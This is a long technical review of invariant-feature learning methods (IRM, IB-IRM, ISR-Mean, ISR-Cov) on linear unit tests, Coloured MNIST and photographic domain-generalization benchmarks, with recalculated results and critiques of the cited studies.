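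Ahuja and colleagues prove corresponding results for classification and regression. For classification, they assume that the label depends only on the invariant features (apart from random flips), that a gap separates the two classes in those features, and that the features stay within the training range. They also assume that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise. Under these assumptions, IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IRM fail. For regression with partially informative invariant features and enough environments, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. IB-IRM is the only method that succeeds in both cases, so they recommend it to anyone who doesn't know which case applies.

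The table gives the measured errors, with the better of ERM and IRMv1 for comparison. The Oracle's error is about 10.4 on Examples 1 and 1s with three environments, about 22 with six, and at most 0.01 on the other tests.

| Test | Better of ERM and IRMv1, 3 env. | IB-ERM, 3 env. | IB-IRM, 3 env. | Better of ERM and IRMv1, 6 env. | IB-ERM, 6 env. | IB-IRM, 6 env. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 23.04 | 32.03 | 25.66 |
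| Example 1s | 11.07 | 12.92 | 11.74 | 22.92 | 31.92 | 25.60 |
| Example 2 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Example 2s | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Example 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Example 3s | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

IB-ERM solves Example 2 and its scrambled version almost perfectly, but on Example 1 it closes only about 14% of the gap between ERM and the Oracle. Even that gain probably comes from shrinking the outputs, since a smaller output leads to less error once the effects are shuffled.

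With three environments, IB-IRM's results fit the recommendation fairly well. IB-IRM solves Example 2 and closes 57% of the gap on Example 1, although IRMv1 alone closes 75%. The two penalties conflict on Example 1 because IRMv1's is zero only if the outputs have the right scale, while the variance penalty falls as the outputs get smaller.

With six environments, the recommendation no longer holds. IB-IRM's error on Example 2 rises from 0.00 to 0.43, almost as high as IRMv1's 0.46, while IB-ERM's stays at 0.02. The standard deviation of IB-IRM's error is 0.11, as expected if about 6% of the runs solved the problem and the rest failed as IRMv1 does. The selection rule would have picked a correct classifier, because its validation error would have been almost zero, so in most runs none of the settings tried can have produced one. It isn't clear why adding environments should cause this, since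 they don't make the task much harder for IB-ERM.

### Removing the directions in which class means vary

None of these methods solves Example 3, where the spurious features point in a different direction in each environment. Wang and colleagues use that variation directly in ISR-Mean, the first of two methods they call invariant-feature subspace recovery. It has four steps:

1. In each environment, average the inputs of all the data points that have label 1.
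2. Find the directions in which these averages differ between environments. Principal component analysis does this by giving each of the ten directions an eigenvalue, which measures how much the averages vary along it.
3. Keep the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, as many as there are invariant features (five in the linear tests). The user has to supply this number.
4. Project the training data onto the directions kept, and fit an ordinary linear classifier to the result.

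In Example 3, the average in environment e consists of an invariant part and a spurious part μ_e. Subtracting the overall average removes the invariant part, so only differences between the μ_e remain. Six environments generally give five independent differences, enough to cover all five spurious dimensions. The five invariant directions therefore have eigenvalues of zero. Scrambling makes no difference, because principal component analysis does not depend on the choice of axes.

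With three environments, there are only two independent differences, so eight directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Only five of these are truly invariant, and ISR-Mean has no basis for choosing the right five.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and more environments than spurious features, ISR-Mean finds the best invariant predictor. They ran experiments with two to ten environments and 50 random seeds. ISR-Mean matched the Oracle on Examples 3 and 3s with six or more environments, while IRMv1 and the other methods they tested needed more environments.

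ISR-Mean's advantage at six environments probably comes from removing nearly invariant features, which IRMv1 penalises only slightly. It can remove such a feature as long as the feature's class averages differ measurably between environments. Each average comes from about 5,000 data points with a noise level of 0.1, so its sampling error is about 0.0014 per coordinate, while the μ_e typically differ by more than 1. ISR-Mean also has no penalty weight to tune, and neither its principal component analysis nor its final classifier can get stuck in a local minimum.

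Both ISR methods also matched the Oracle on Examples 2 and 2s with few environments, although the theorem for ISR-Mean does not cover these tests. The theorem requires that no environment's spurious average be an affine combination of the others. For cows, the average background feature is 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 in the three environments, and 0.94 is halfway between the other two. This does no harm here because all five background features carry the same information, so ISR-Mean needs to find only one direction. Once it has removed that direction, even a small weight on the animal features gives the right sign. Wang and colleagues list the scale of the animal features as 0.02, twice the value in the original equations, which would make the task somewhat easier for every method.

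### A covariance method and a changed Example 3

The second method, ISR-Cov, compares the spread of the data instead of its averages. It computes the covariance matrix of the label-1 inputs in two environments and subtracts one from the other. If the invariant features have the same noise in both, their part cancels, leaving

(σ₁² − σ₂²) · BBᵀ

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the spurious features' noise levels in the two environments, and B is the matrix that maps the spurious features into the inputs. This difference is zero along the invariant directions, so two environments are enough, however many spurious features there are. If σ₁ and σ₂ are close, sampling error can hide the difference, so the version used in the experiments combines the results from several pairs of environments.

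In Example 3 all features have the same noise level in every environment, so the difference is zero in every direction and ISR-Cov cannot tell the invariant features from the spurious ones. Wang and colleagues therefore created Examples 3′ and 3s′, in which each environment draws the noise level of its spurious features uniformly between 0.1 and 0.3, while the invariant features keep a level of 0.1. ISR-Cov matched the Oracle on both with two or more environments. The other methods did about as well as on the original versions.

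This result confirms the theory but is weak evidence that ISR-Cov is useful more generally, because its designers built Example 3′ by adding the one kind of variation the method needs. They are open about this, and Aubin and colleagues had invited researchers to extend the suite. Still, scores on Example 3′ aren't comparable with scores on Example 3.

### How many environments IRM needs

The theorem in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* concerns a problem very similar to Example 3. The label is +1 or −1, and both the invariant and the spurious features are Gaussian, with means that change sign with the label. The spurious means μ_e and noise levels σ_e depend on the environment. The model sees a linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data. A linear representation can then be written as

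Φ = A·x_inv + B·x_spu

Let E be the number of training environments and d_spu the number of spurious features. Under mild conditions, the theorem has two parts:

- If E > d_spu, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier has B = 0, so it ignores the spurious features.
- If E ≤ d_spu, there is a representation that satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. Its matrix B has rank d_spu + 1 − E.

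The global minimum of the IRM objective is the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. With five spurious features and three environments, the rank is 3, which is also the number of dimensions of false invariant features in Example 3.

The proof of the second part constructs a false feature from a direction p that satisfies p·μ_e = k·σ_e² in every environment, with the same constant k. Along p, the class averages are ±k·σ_e² and the variance is σ_e². The best weight for separating two such Gaussians is twice the average divided by the variance, which is 2k in every environment. The feature therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, which applies only to the classifier, even though the feature's distribution changes between environments.

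Another theorem in the same paper shows that a predictor based only on spurious features can have a lower error than the best invariant one. When the classes are equally common, this happens in any environment where the spurious feature's class averages lie further from the boundary, in standard deviations of the noise, than the invariant features' do. In Example 3, that distance is about 2.2 for the invariant features. For the best spurious feature, it is typically 8.9 with three environments and 3.0 with five. A researcher who went from three environments to five would therefore usually see no benefit from IRM, even if they solved its training problem perfectly.

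Example 3 falls slightly outside the theorem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the theorem also requires the spurious noise to vary between environments. If the noise is the same in every environment, a common best classifier requires B·μ_e to be the same too, which gives the earlier equation count and the same threshold of six. For the same numbers of features, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* uses the original IRM theory to derive a requirement of at least seven environments.

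Aubin and colleagues report that IRMv1 and AND-mask approach the best possible error on Example 3 at about d_spu + 1 (six) environments. In later runs by Ahuja and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, however, IRMv1 still fell short of the Oracle with six environments.

The suite's tuning rule probably widens the gap between theory and measurement. Aubin and colleagues choose the hyperparameters that give the lowest error on validation data in which the spurious features still predict the label. The invariant predictor is wrong on about 1.3% of these data, and a predictor that also uses the spurious features can do better. The rule therefore favours settings with a weak penalty, as training-domain validation did on Coloured MNIST. This problem doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the constraint holds exactly.

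### Does IRMv1's success depend on the scale of the weights?

IRMv1's clearest success was on Example 1, where the matrices linking causes, target and effects always have entries with a standard deviation of 1. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, changed that scale in a closely related regression problem. They drew the entries from a Gaussian written as G(0, 0.35) or G(0, 0.1) and tested four versions of the problem, with and without a hidden common cause under each of two noise models. In all four, IRMv1 beat ERM at the larger scale and lost to it at the smaller one.

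Their description of the first distribution, G(0, 0.35), cannot be right. They write that each weight of the correct predictor has a 70% chance of lying between 0.5 and 1.5. The target is a sum of several coordinates, so each of these weights is a sum of Gaussian entries and is therefore Gaussian with mean zero. No Gaussian with mean zero puts more than about 24% of its probability between 0.5 and 1.5. Including the range from −1.5 to −0.5 would raise this limit only to about 48%.

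If 0.35 is a standard deviation and the target sums five coordinates, as in the linear tests, a weight has about a 23% chance of falling in this range. A distribution centred on 1 could give 70%, but only with a standard deviation of about 0.48. Their claim that a weight almost never falls in this range under G(0, 0.1) does hold if 0.1 is a standard deviation, since the chance is then about 1%. So the experiment probably compares typical weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, and the larger setting is less similar to the original all-ones problem than they suggest.

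Changing the scale also changes the problem. Suppose the target has one cause and one effect, and all the noise variances equal 1. If both links have a strength of 0.35, the cause explains 11% of the variation in the target, and adding the effect removes 11% of the remaining error. At a strength of 0.1, both figures fall to 1%. ERM then gains little from using the effect and loses little when the effect becomes unreliable, so IRMv1 has almost no room to improve on it. Always predicting zero has no IRMv1 penalty and gives an error only 1% higher than using the cause, so IRMv1 can easily fail by settling on that predictor.

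Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRMv1 does badly when the correct weights are far from 1, the value at which it fixes its classifier. This explanation is doubtful. The classifier multiplies the output of Φ, which can have any scale, so the correct predictor has no penalty whether its weights are large or small.

They also mention poor tuning of λ, which seems a more likely explanation. With squared error, dividing all outputs and targets by ten makes the error 100 times smaller but the penalty 10,000 times smaller. λ would have to be 100 times larger to keep the balance, so a search range that suits one scale may not suit another. Their criticism of the benchmark is fair in either case, because results on Example 1 cover only one scale.

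### Better tuning and a revised suite

The suite's tuning rule is another reason to think that Example 2 is the problem De Bartolomeis and colleagues found could be solved by better tuning alone. On Example 2, the correct classifier has zero validation error and a background-only classifier has about 3%, so a wider search would find and keep the correct one. But on Examples 1 and 3, using the spurious features lowers the validation error, so more tuning under the same rule would tend to select worse models.

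If so, a low score on Example 2 may reflect the search range more than the method. Likewise, IB-ERM's advantage over ERM on this example could shrink if ERM used a learning rate high enough to grow the animal weights within 10,000 steps.

In the same 2022 paper, De Bartolomeis and colleagues proposed an enhanced version of the suite, on which AND-mask did best among the algorithms they evaluated. They also report that an image classification experiment with artificial spurious correlations supports their findings. Two of the three authors, Antonio Orvieto and Giambattista Parascandolo, had helped develop AND-mask, so independent confirmation would make the result more convincing, especially as the ranking depends on how well the researchers tuned each method.

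AND-mask had already shown promise on the original tests. Averaged over the three environments, its error on Example 1 was 10.59, against 10.42 for the Oracle and 11.15 for IRMv1. On Example 3 its error was 0.34, while ERM, IRMv1 and IGA were all close to 0.5. But scrambling raised AND-mask's errors to 11.24 and 0.47. Aubin and colleagues also found that it collapsed on Example 3s even with more environments. A lead for AND-mask therefore means much more on scrambled problems than on problems where each coordinate is either invariant or spurious.

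### Discovery or assumption?

The later methods do best on tests whose equations match their assumptions:

| Method | Main assumption | Close to the Oracle | Far from the Oracle | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | The best classifier is the same in every environment | 1, 1s | 2, 2s; 3, 3s with few environments | none |
| IB-ERM | The invariant features contain all the information about the label | 2, 2s | 1, 1s, 3, 3s | none |
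| ISR-Mean | Within each class, the invariant features have the same average everywhere | 2, 2s; 3, 3s from six environments | 3, 3s with fewer environments | 1, 1s |

One explanation is that such a method passes because its assumptions match the test data. The theory behind ISR-Mean describes nearly the same data as Example 3, and the user sets how many invariant features the method keeps. A small change to Example 2 would make ISR-Mean fail. If the animal features were twice as large in one environment, the labelling rule would stay the same, and a classifier based on the animal would still be right everywhere. But the cows' average would now vary along the animal direction, so ISR-Mean would discard that direction along with the background and keep almost nothing useful.

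Researchers also choose which tests to run. ISR needs class averages, so Wang and colleagues left out the regression problems. Koyama and Yamaguchi describe IGA as competitive on two of the three unit tests. Their theory requires the full distribution of the target, given the invariant features, to be the same in every environment. In Example 1 the noise in the target varies between environments, so no useful feature can meet this requirement. Aubin and colleagues found that IGA's average error on Example 1 was 17.5, worse than ERM's 13.4.

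The other answer is that these methods do discover something. ISR-Mean is given the number of directions to keep, but not which ones. Every repetition has new random spurious means and, in the scrambled tests, a new rotation, so ISR-Mean has to find a five-dimensional space within ten dimensions from the data alone. It also starts to succeed at exactly the number of environments its theory predicts. A method with the answer built in, such as one that always used the first five coordinates, would pass the plain tests with a single environment and fail the scrambled ones.

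Every method also needs some assumption. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in linear classification, if the invariant features leave a gap between the classes in training and can take new values at test time, every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment. This is because more than one boundary fits the training data perfectly, and the data don't determine which is right in the new region. Making assumptions is therefore not in itself a reason to reject ISR-Mean.

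Both answers are right about different things. A good score shows that a method can find the invariant features when its assumptions hold, but not that the method or its user can detect whether they hold, which is the harder problem with real data. A fairer comparison would run every method with one fixed procedure on all six tests, including those that violate that method's assumptions, and then vary the equations. Unlike Example 3′, Xiao and Madhyastha's change of scale was a test of this kind, because they didn't choose it to suit the method.

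With enough environments, users of ISR-Mean can sometimes work out the number of invariant features from the data instead of assuming it. With six environments and ten dimensions, the method always finds at least five eigenvalues of zero, however many features are invariant, so the user has to know the number in advance. With seven environments, the averages could vary in six directions. If they vary measurably in only five, there are five spurious features and five invariant ones.

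## How far results on synthetic shifts carry over to natural ones

A result on Coloured MNIST can support two claims about other data. The first is that ERM can follow a cue so closely that its accuracy falls to 10% when the cue reverses. One well-built example is enough to show that this failure is possible, whatever happens on photographs. The second is that the benchmark's ranking of methods predicts which will work elsewhere. This claim needs evidence from other datasets, and Ye and colleagues collected a good deal of it by running ERM and 15 other methods on seven datasets.

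### Measuring the shift in a photographic dataset

The definitions of diversity shift and correlation shift assume that someone can list the features that don't determine the label. Nobody can do this for photographs, so Ye and colleagues estimate both quantities:

1. They train a network to tell training images from test images, and give it each image's label as well. To succeed, the network has to pick out features whose distribution, or whose link to the label, differs between the two.
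2. They reduce each image to eight such features and estimate how densely the training and test images fill each region of that space.
3. Regions that only one of the two sets occupies count towards diversity shift. Regions that both occupy, but with different labels, count towards correlation shift.

| Dataset | Content | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 0.92 | 0.00 |
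| PACS | photos, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | objects in four styles | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a new test set for ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | hair colour, with gender as the cue | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | animals and vehicles, with setting as the cue | 0.11 | 0.24 |

They published no estimate for Rotated MNIST, but its calculated values of 1 and 0 place it near Terra Incognita and PACS.

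Most datasets lie close to one axis or the other. The photographs in CelebA and NICO are natural, but Ye and colleagues chose the training and test splits to imitate Coloured MNIST. Of the three photographic datasets in the table with a large correlation shift, only ImageNet-V2 has a shift that nobody arranged, and people can hardly see any difference between its images and those in the original ImageNet.

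The estimates are better at identifying the type of shift in a dataset than at measuring its size. With a colour-flip probability of 0.1 in training and 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 at test, the true correlation shift is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. (These values are calculated from the published constructions and tables, as are others below that no source reports.) The estimates were 0.18, 0.34, 0.48 and 0.67, which are in the right order and only 10% to 20% too low.

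In NICO, animals make up about 4% of the training photographs taken on snow or on a beach but 90% of the test ones, and the proportions in forest and on grass reverse in the same way. The correlation shift in the setting is therefore 0.86, larger than the 0.75 for Coloured MNIST, but the estimate is only 0.24, probably because a network can't learn to recognise snow and forest reliably from about 4,000 photographs. The estimates also depend on the network used. Some networks gave PACS a diversity shift above 1, which the definition rules out.

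### Do the leaders on Coloured MNIST lead elsewhere?

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for six of the 16 methods. MMD matches feature distributions across environments. RSC (representation self-challenging) suppresses, during training, the features a network relies on most, so that the network has to learn others. Ye and colleagues used test-domain selection for Coloured MNIST and CelebA.

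| Method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| V-REx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | 81.7 | 38.3 |
| Group DRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | 80.4 | 36.8 |
| RSC | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 43.6 |

IRM leads ERM by 30 points on Coloured MNIST and by about one point on NICO, which is well within the error bars. It trails ERM on the other three datasets. Ye and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently better than ERM under both kinds of shift, and that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

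The results also suggest that different methods suit different shifts. Each method gains a point for every dataset on which it scores above ERM's error bar and loses a point for every dataset on which it scores below it. By this measure, RSC, MMD and SagNet (a method that discourages reliance on image style) do better than ERM under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift. V-REx and Group DRO do the reverse.

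This second conclusion is less secure. Under correlation shift, V-REx and Group DRO score points only on Coloured MNIST, where Group DRO's 32.5% accuracy is well below random guessing. Without that dataset, no method has a positive score. MMD leads under diversity shift because it beats ERM on three datasets, each by half a percentage point or less, and in the scoring these wins outweigh a loss of more than four percentage points on Terra Incognita. MMD's average accuracy under diversity shift is lower than ERM's.

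Ranking all 16 methods on each dataset and comparing the orders tests the prediction claim more directly. A rank correlation of 1 means two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The Coloured MNIST ranking correlates at −0.16 with CelebA's, −0.13 with NICO's and −0.16 with Terra Incognita's. Values this close to zero are typical of unrelated rankings of 16 methods.

Whether two datasets have the same kind of shift is no better a guide to whether their rankings agree. CelebA and NICO both have a correlation shift, but their rankings correlate at only 0.02. The only strong correlation, 0.69, is between NICO and Terra Incognita, which have different kinds of shift.

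These numbers don't show that Coloured MNIST is an unusually bad predictor, because the photographic rankings are too unreliable for any benchmark to predict accurately. All 16 scores on CelebA lie within three points of one another, with standard errors of up to 1.4. Rankings on Terra Incognita also differ between studies. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists results for the same four camera locations, and for the 11 methods that also appear in the study by Ye and colleagues, the two rankings correlate at only 0.17. MLDG trails ERM by one point in one table and by 15 in the other.

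### Why IRM's lead disappears on photographs

NICO should suit IRM, because the link between setting and label varies between the two training environments and then reverses at test, as the link between colour and label does in Coloured MNIST. The important difference between the two datasets is probably label noise. Coloured MNIST flips some labels on purpose, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 85% of the time. NICO's labels are not flipped, so although the setting alone gives the right answer for 96% of the training photographs, the animal or vehicle itself should be a better guide. In CelebA, gender alone is right 94% of the time, and hair colour should again be better.

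ERM's scores fit this explanation. A model that classified images by their setting would get 10% on NICO's test set, but ERM gets 72%, so it must be relying mostly on the object. CS-CMNIST, the ten-class version of Coloured MNIST without label noise, is therefore a better guide to results on NICO than the original Coloured MNIST. On CS-CMNIST, IRM beat ERM by only about a point.

There is some evidence in the other direction. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared several methods on Coloured MNIST, on Waterbirds (birds on artificially matched land or water backgrounds) and on Spawrious (synthetic images of dogs with different backgrounds). They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handles worst:

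| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| IRM | 64.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 35.2 |
| MMD | 62.0 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 54.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 55.4 |

IRM's lead over ERM on Coloured MNIST carries over to Waterbirds, where it is larger, and to the easy version of Spawrious. On the hard version of Spawrious, IRM is 20 points behind ERM.

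The Waterbirds result may be due more to sampling than to IRM. Medina and colleagues trained ERM on random batches but sampled equal numbers of images from each environment or group for the other methods, which can make rare combinations of bird and background more common in training. The six established methods with balanced sampling all had a worst-group accuracy between 84% and 86%, although their penalties are very different. Training ERM with the same sampling would show how much of the gain comes from the penalties.

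The same caution applies to their method, eX2L, which scores highest on Coloured MNIST and on the hard version of Spawrious. It trains one network to predict the label and another to predict the cue, and penalises overlap between the image regions the two rely on. But it also samples every combination of label and cue equally often, so colour doesn't predict the label in Coloured MNIST even without the penalty.

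The size of a method's lead on a synthetic benchmark doesn't reliably carry over to natural shifts either. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report that CRO is about 66 points ahead of established methods on the reversed environment of Coloured MNIST. They describe its performance as competitive on PACS and OfficeHome, where they expect its causal assumption to hold only approximately.

### Natural benchmarks where ERM is hard to beat

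*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concluded that a carefully implemented ERM was state of the art across all the datasets in DomainBed, most of which are photographic. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* reports small differences between methods on Terra Incognita, where ERM averages 53.0% and the 11 established methods listed with it range from 50.5% to 54.4%. Only Mixup, which trains on blends of images, beats ERM. It leads by eight points at one location and trails slightly on average at the other three. The table also includes a reproduction of ERM that scores 48.6%, which is further from the original ERM result than any of the 11 methods.

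WILDS covers shifts that arise when people use models in practice. Its sources include medical images, satellite images and text, according to Dimitriadis and colleagues. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, consists of small images of tissue from five hospitals, which differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the slides. Ye and colleagues found that ERM scored 94.7% on Camelyon17 and that 14 of the other 15 methods scored within 1.2 points of that.

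Jalaldoust and Bareinboim take DomainBed and WILDS as evidence that existing methods don't consistently improve on ERM under the same protocol. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the structure the methods assume and what real problems require. A different explanation is that relying on spurious features doesn't lower scores on these benchmarks, so methods that remove those features don't score higher.

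### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, plotting models' accuracy after a shift against their accuracy on data like the training data gives points close to a rising line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, means that the model with the best ordinary accuracy also tends to be the best after the shift. A user would then have little need for special training methods.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark cannot test robustness to spurious correlation if accuracy before the shift and accuracy after it rise together across models. In a suitable test, relying on a spurious feature that raises accuracy before the shift has to lower it afterwards, so the two accuracies should not rise together.

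Coloured MNIST makes the argument concrete. Take models that read every digit correctly but follow colour on a share s of the digits where colour and shape disagree. Their accuracy in per cent is

pooled training data: 75 + 10s

test data at colour-flip probability p: 75 + (25 − 100p)s

At p = 0.9, test accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in training. At p = 0.2, it rises by half a point. This is still a shift, because colour predicts the label less well than in training, where p averages 0.15, but the models that use colour most do best after it. The direction changes at p = 0.25, where colour becomes no more accurate than shape. On a benchmark with p below 0.25, a colour-based model would rank first, and a method that removed colour would look worse than ERM.

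*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that the choice of training environments matters as much. Its experiments added a fourth environment to the usual three. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new environment, accuracy on the reversed environment stayed far below accuracy on the others. When colour matched only 20% of the time, the gap mostly closed.

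This follows from the log-odds weights of colour and shape. With the reversed environment held out, colour matches the label 80% of the time on average in training after the first addition, which gives it a weight of 1.39, more than shape's 1.10. After the second, the average is 63% and colour's weight is 0.55, so ERM alone follows shape. Similarly, a natural benchmark with many varied environments may contain enough exceptions to a cue to stop ERM from relying on it.

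However, a rising line doesn't prove that a benchmark is unsuitable. If all the models ignore colour but differ in how well they read digits, each point gained in training is also gained at test, even at p = 0.9, so the line rises. The benchmark would still expose an added model that relied on colour. The plot therefore has to include both models that rely on the cue and models that don't.

Unsuitable benchmarks may explain some of the ties with ERM, but not all of them. NICO's test set reverses the cue almost as completely as Coloured MNIST does, so methods that remove spurious features should do well on it, but none of the 15 methods clearly beat ERM. The worst-group results on Waterbirds fit this explanation better, since ERM did badly and every alternative did well, although the difference in sampling makes that comparison less reliable.

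Before this dispute, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) had used its variant of Coloured MNIST to show that label noise in the training data can reverse the pattern. It attributes the reversal to this noise combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that are irrelevant to the label. A network can use these features to memorise wrong labels, and then makes mistakes when the features change.

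In that experiment the link between colour and label only weakened at test, so the pattern can break without a complete reversal. The 2024 work treated the break as a danger for people who train on noisy data. A year later, Salaudeen and colleagues treated the absence of a break as a fault in the benchmark. The two views are compatible, since someone choosing a model wants the pattern to hold, whereas someone testing a method for removing spurious features needs a dataset where it doesn't.

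### When a spurious cue is easy to remove

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a theoretical reason why success with colour might not transfer. It constructs problems in which the training environments contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, but no fast algorithm can find it, although an exhaustive search could with a moderate amount of data. The proof assumes that a certain problem of finding a few useful features among many is computationally hard, and the result applies to the worst case, not to typical datasets.

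The spurious feature in this construction is easy to spot because its link to the label varies between environments, but finding the invariant feature among many useless ones takes a long time. Similarly, recognising the animal in a photograph is harder than noticing the grass.

The paper then gives four conditions, any one of which makes the problem manageable under some further assumptions:

- **Sparsity:** only a few input features are invariant, so a search through small sets can find them.
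- **Spectral separation:** a matrix that compares the environments has clearly different eigenvalues for invariant and spurious directions. ISR-Mean depends on a gap of this kind.
- **Simple statistics:** the correlation of a spurious feature with the label varies between environments, while that of an invariant feature stays the same.
- **No correlation within environments:** the invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated in each environment, so an algorithm can test them one at a time.

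According to the paper, Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet the third condition because their cues are low-dimensional and shift strongly, while the subtler and higher-dimensional shifts in DomainBed may not meet the last three. Colour in Coloured MNIST is an extreme case of a low-dimensional cue that shifts strongly. With labels and colours coded as +1 and −1, their correlation is 0.8 in one of the original training environments and 0.6 in the other, while shape's correlation with the label is 0.5 in both. With 25,000 images in each environment, the difference of 0.2 is about 32 standard errors. Anyone who already had colour and shape as separate features could identify the spurious one by comparing these correlations. The same simple comparison isn't available for the background of a wildlife photograph, because no single number describes the background.

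ERM looks surprisingly good in the paper's own Coloured MNIST results. In the table, "gap" is the difference in colour-flip probability between training environments, and scores are percentages.

| Gap | Training images | ERM, shifted test | IRM, shifted test | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 54 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 69 | 76 |
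| 0.8 | 2,000 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 76 | 84 |

With a gap of 0.4 and 2,000 images, ERM reached 90%, compared with 17% in the original experiment, but the two results can't come from the same benchmark. A model that saw only grey images scored 93%, which would be impossible if a quarter of the test labels were wrong, so this version must have little or no label noise at test. It also uses far fewer images and gaps up to eight times the original 0.1. The paper doesn't state the label noise or how the test set was coloured.

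The results support the paper's advice to collect more varied environments, but not necessarily its explanation. As the gap between the environments' colour-flip probabilities grows from 0 to 0.8, worst-group accuracy rises almost as much for ERM (22 points) as for IRM (23 points). With two equally large environments and a gap of 0.8, the average colour-flip probability must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Colour is then almost useless for predicting the label in the pooled data, so ERM would learn shape without comparing environments.

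IRM is also seven points ahead when the gap is zero. The environments then have identical colouring, so in theory comparing them can reveal nothing. The advantage must come from something else, perhaps tuning or the general effect of a penalty.

In the same paper, IRM's worst-group accuracy is also six points higher than ERM's on both CelebA and Waterbirds when the cue is strong. This ranking matches the one on Coloured MNIST but differs from the CelebA result of Ye and colleagues, who measured average accuracy on a test set with equal groups. So whether IRM's lead carries over to CelebA seems to depend partly on the experimental set-up and the measure used.

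### What the synthetic sets leave out

The environment labels in Coloured MNIST are exact, but in practice a hospital or camera location is only a rough proxy for whatever makes the cue vary, and some images may be in the wrong group. If a quarter of the images in each Coloured MNIST training environment were swapped with images from the other, the gap between the colour-flip probabilities would halve. ERM would be unaffected because the pooled data would be the same, but IRMv1 would need about four times the penalty weight to favour shape over colour.

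Natural images also contain many cues at once. Bae and colleagues' experiment with colour and a corner patch showed that a second cue can defeat IRMv1. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a general condition of at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, as in Example 3 of the linear unit tests. PACS has three training environments for each test environment, which is enough for two spurious dimensions, but a change from photographs to sketches alters colour, texture, shading and background together. Three environments may still be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. However, success with two environments of digit images is very little evidence that a method can handle so many cues changing together.

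Cues in natural data can be partly useful, as in Slavutsky and Blei's example of hospitals with different diagnostic criteria. A benchmark that rewards a model for ignoring a cue entirely does not test whether the model can give a partly useful cue the right weight.

The networks in the standard Coloured MNIST experiments start from random weights, whereas most photographic experiments start from pretrained features. Ye and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet for every photographic dataset except NICO, whose contents overlap heavily with ImageNet's. A pretrained network can already recognise many objects, so it is less likely to rely on the background just because the background is easier to learn. Pretraining may help explain why ERM is so hard to beat on PACS, but it can't explain ERM's performance on NICO.

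Researchers could add each of these to a synthetic dataset one at a time. For example, they could move a known share of images into the wrong environment and measure how quickly each method's performance declines. This would keep the known answer that makes synthetic data useful while testing the conditions under which the results are supposed to transfer.

### Can a method fail on digits and succeed on photographs?

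The usual defence of synthetic benchmarks is that a method that fails on a problem with a known answer should not be expected to succeed on a harder one. If that is right, no method should do badly on Coloured MNIST and well on natural data.

RSC comes closest to a counterexample. It scored 28.6% on Coloured MNIST, slightly below ERM, but beat ERM on NICO, PACS, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. The leads on NICO (2.2 points) and Terra Incognita (one point) are within the combined error bars, and the lead on Camelyon17 is only 0.2 points. The 1.3-point lead on PACS looks real. But RSC was slightly behind ERM on OfficeHome, and on ImageNet-V2 it was the worst of the four methods tested, scoring 28.3% to ERM's 32.4%.

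Even so, RSC shows a flaw in the defence. The original Coloured MNIST was built to test methods that compare environments, and RSC doesn't use environment labels. In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so a method trained only on those data has little to make it prefer shape. RSC's low score was therefore predictable, and is weak evidence about whether suppressing dominant features helps with sketches and cartoons, where no cue reverses.

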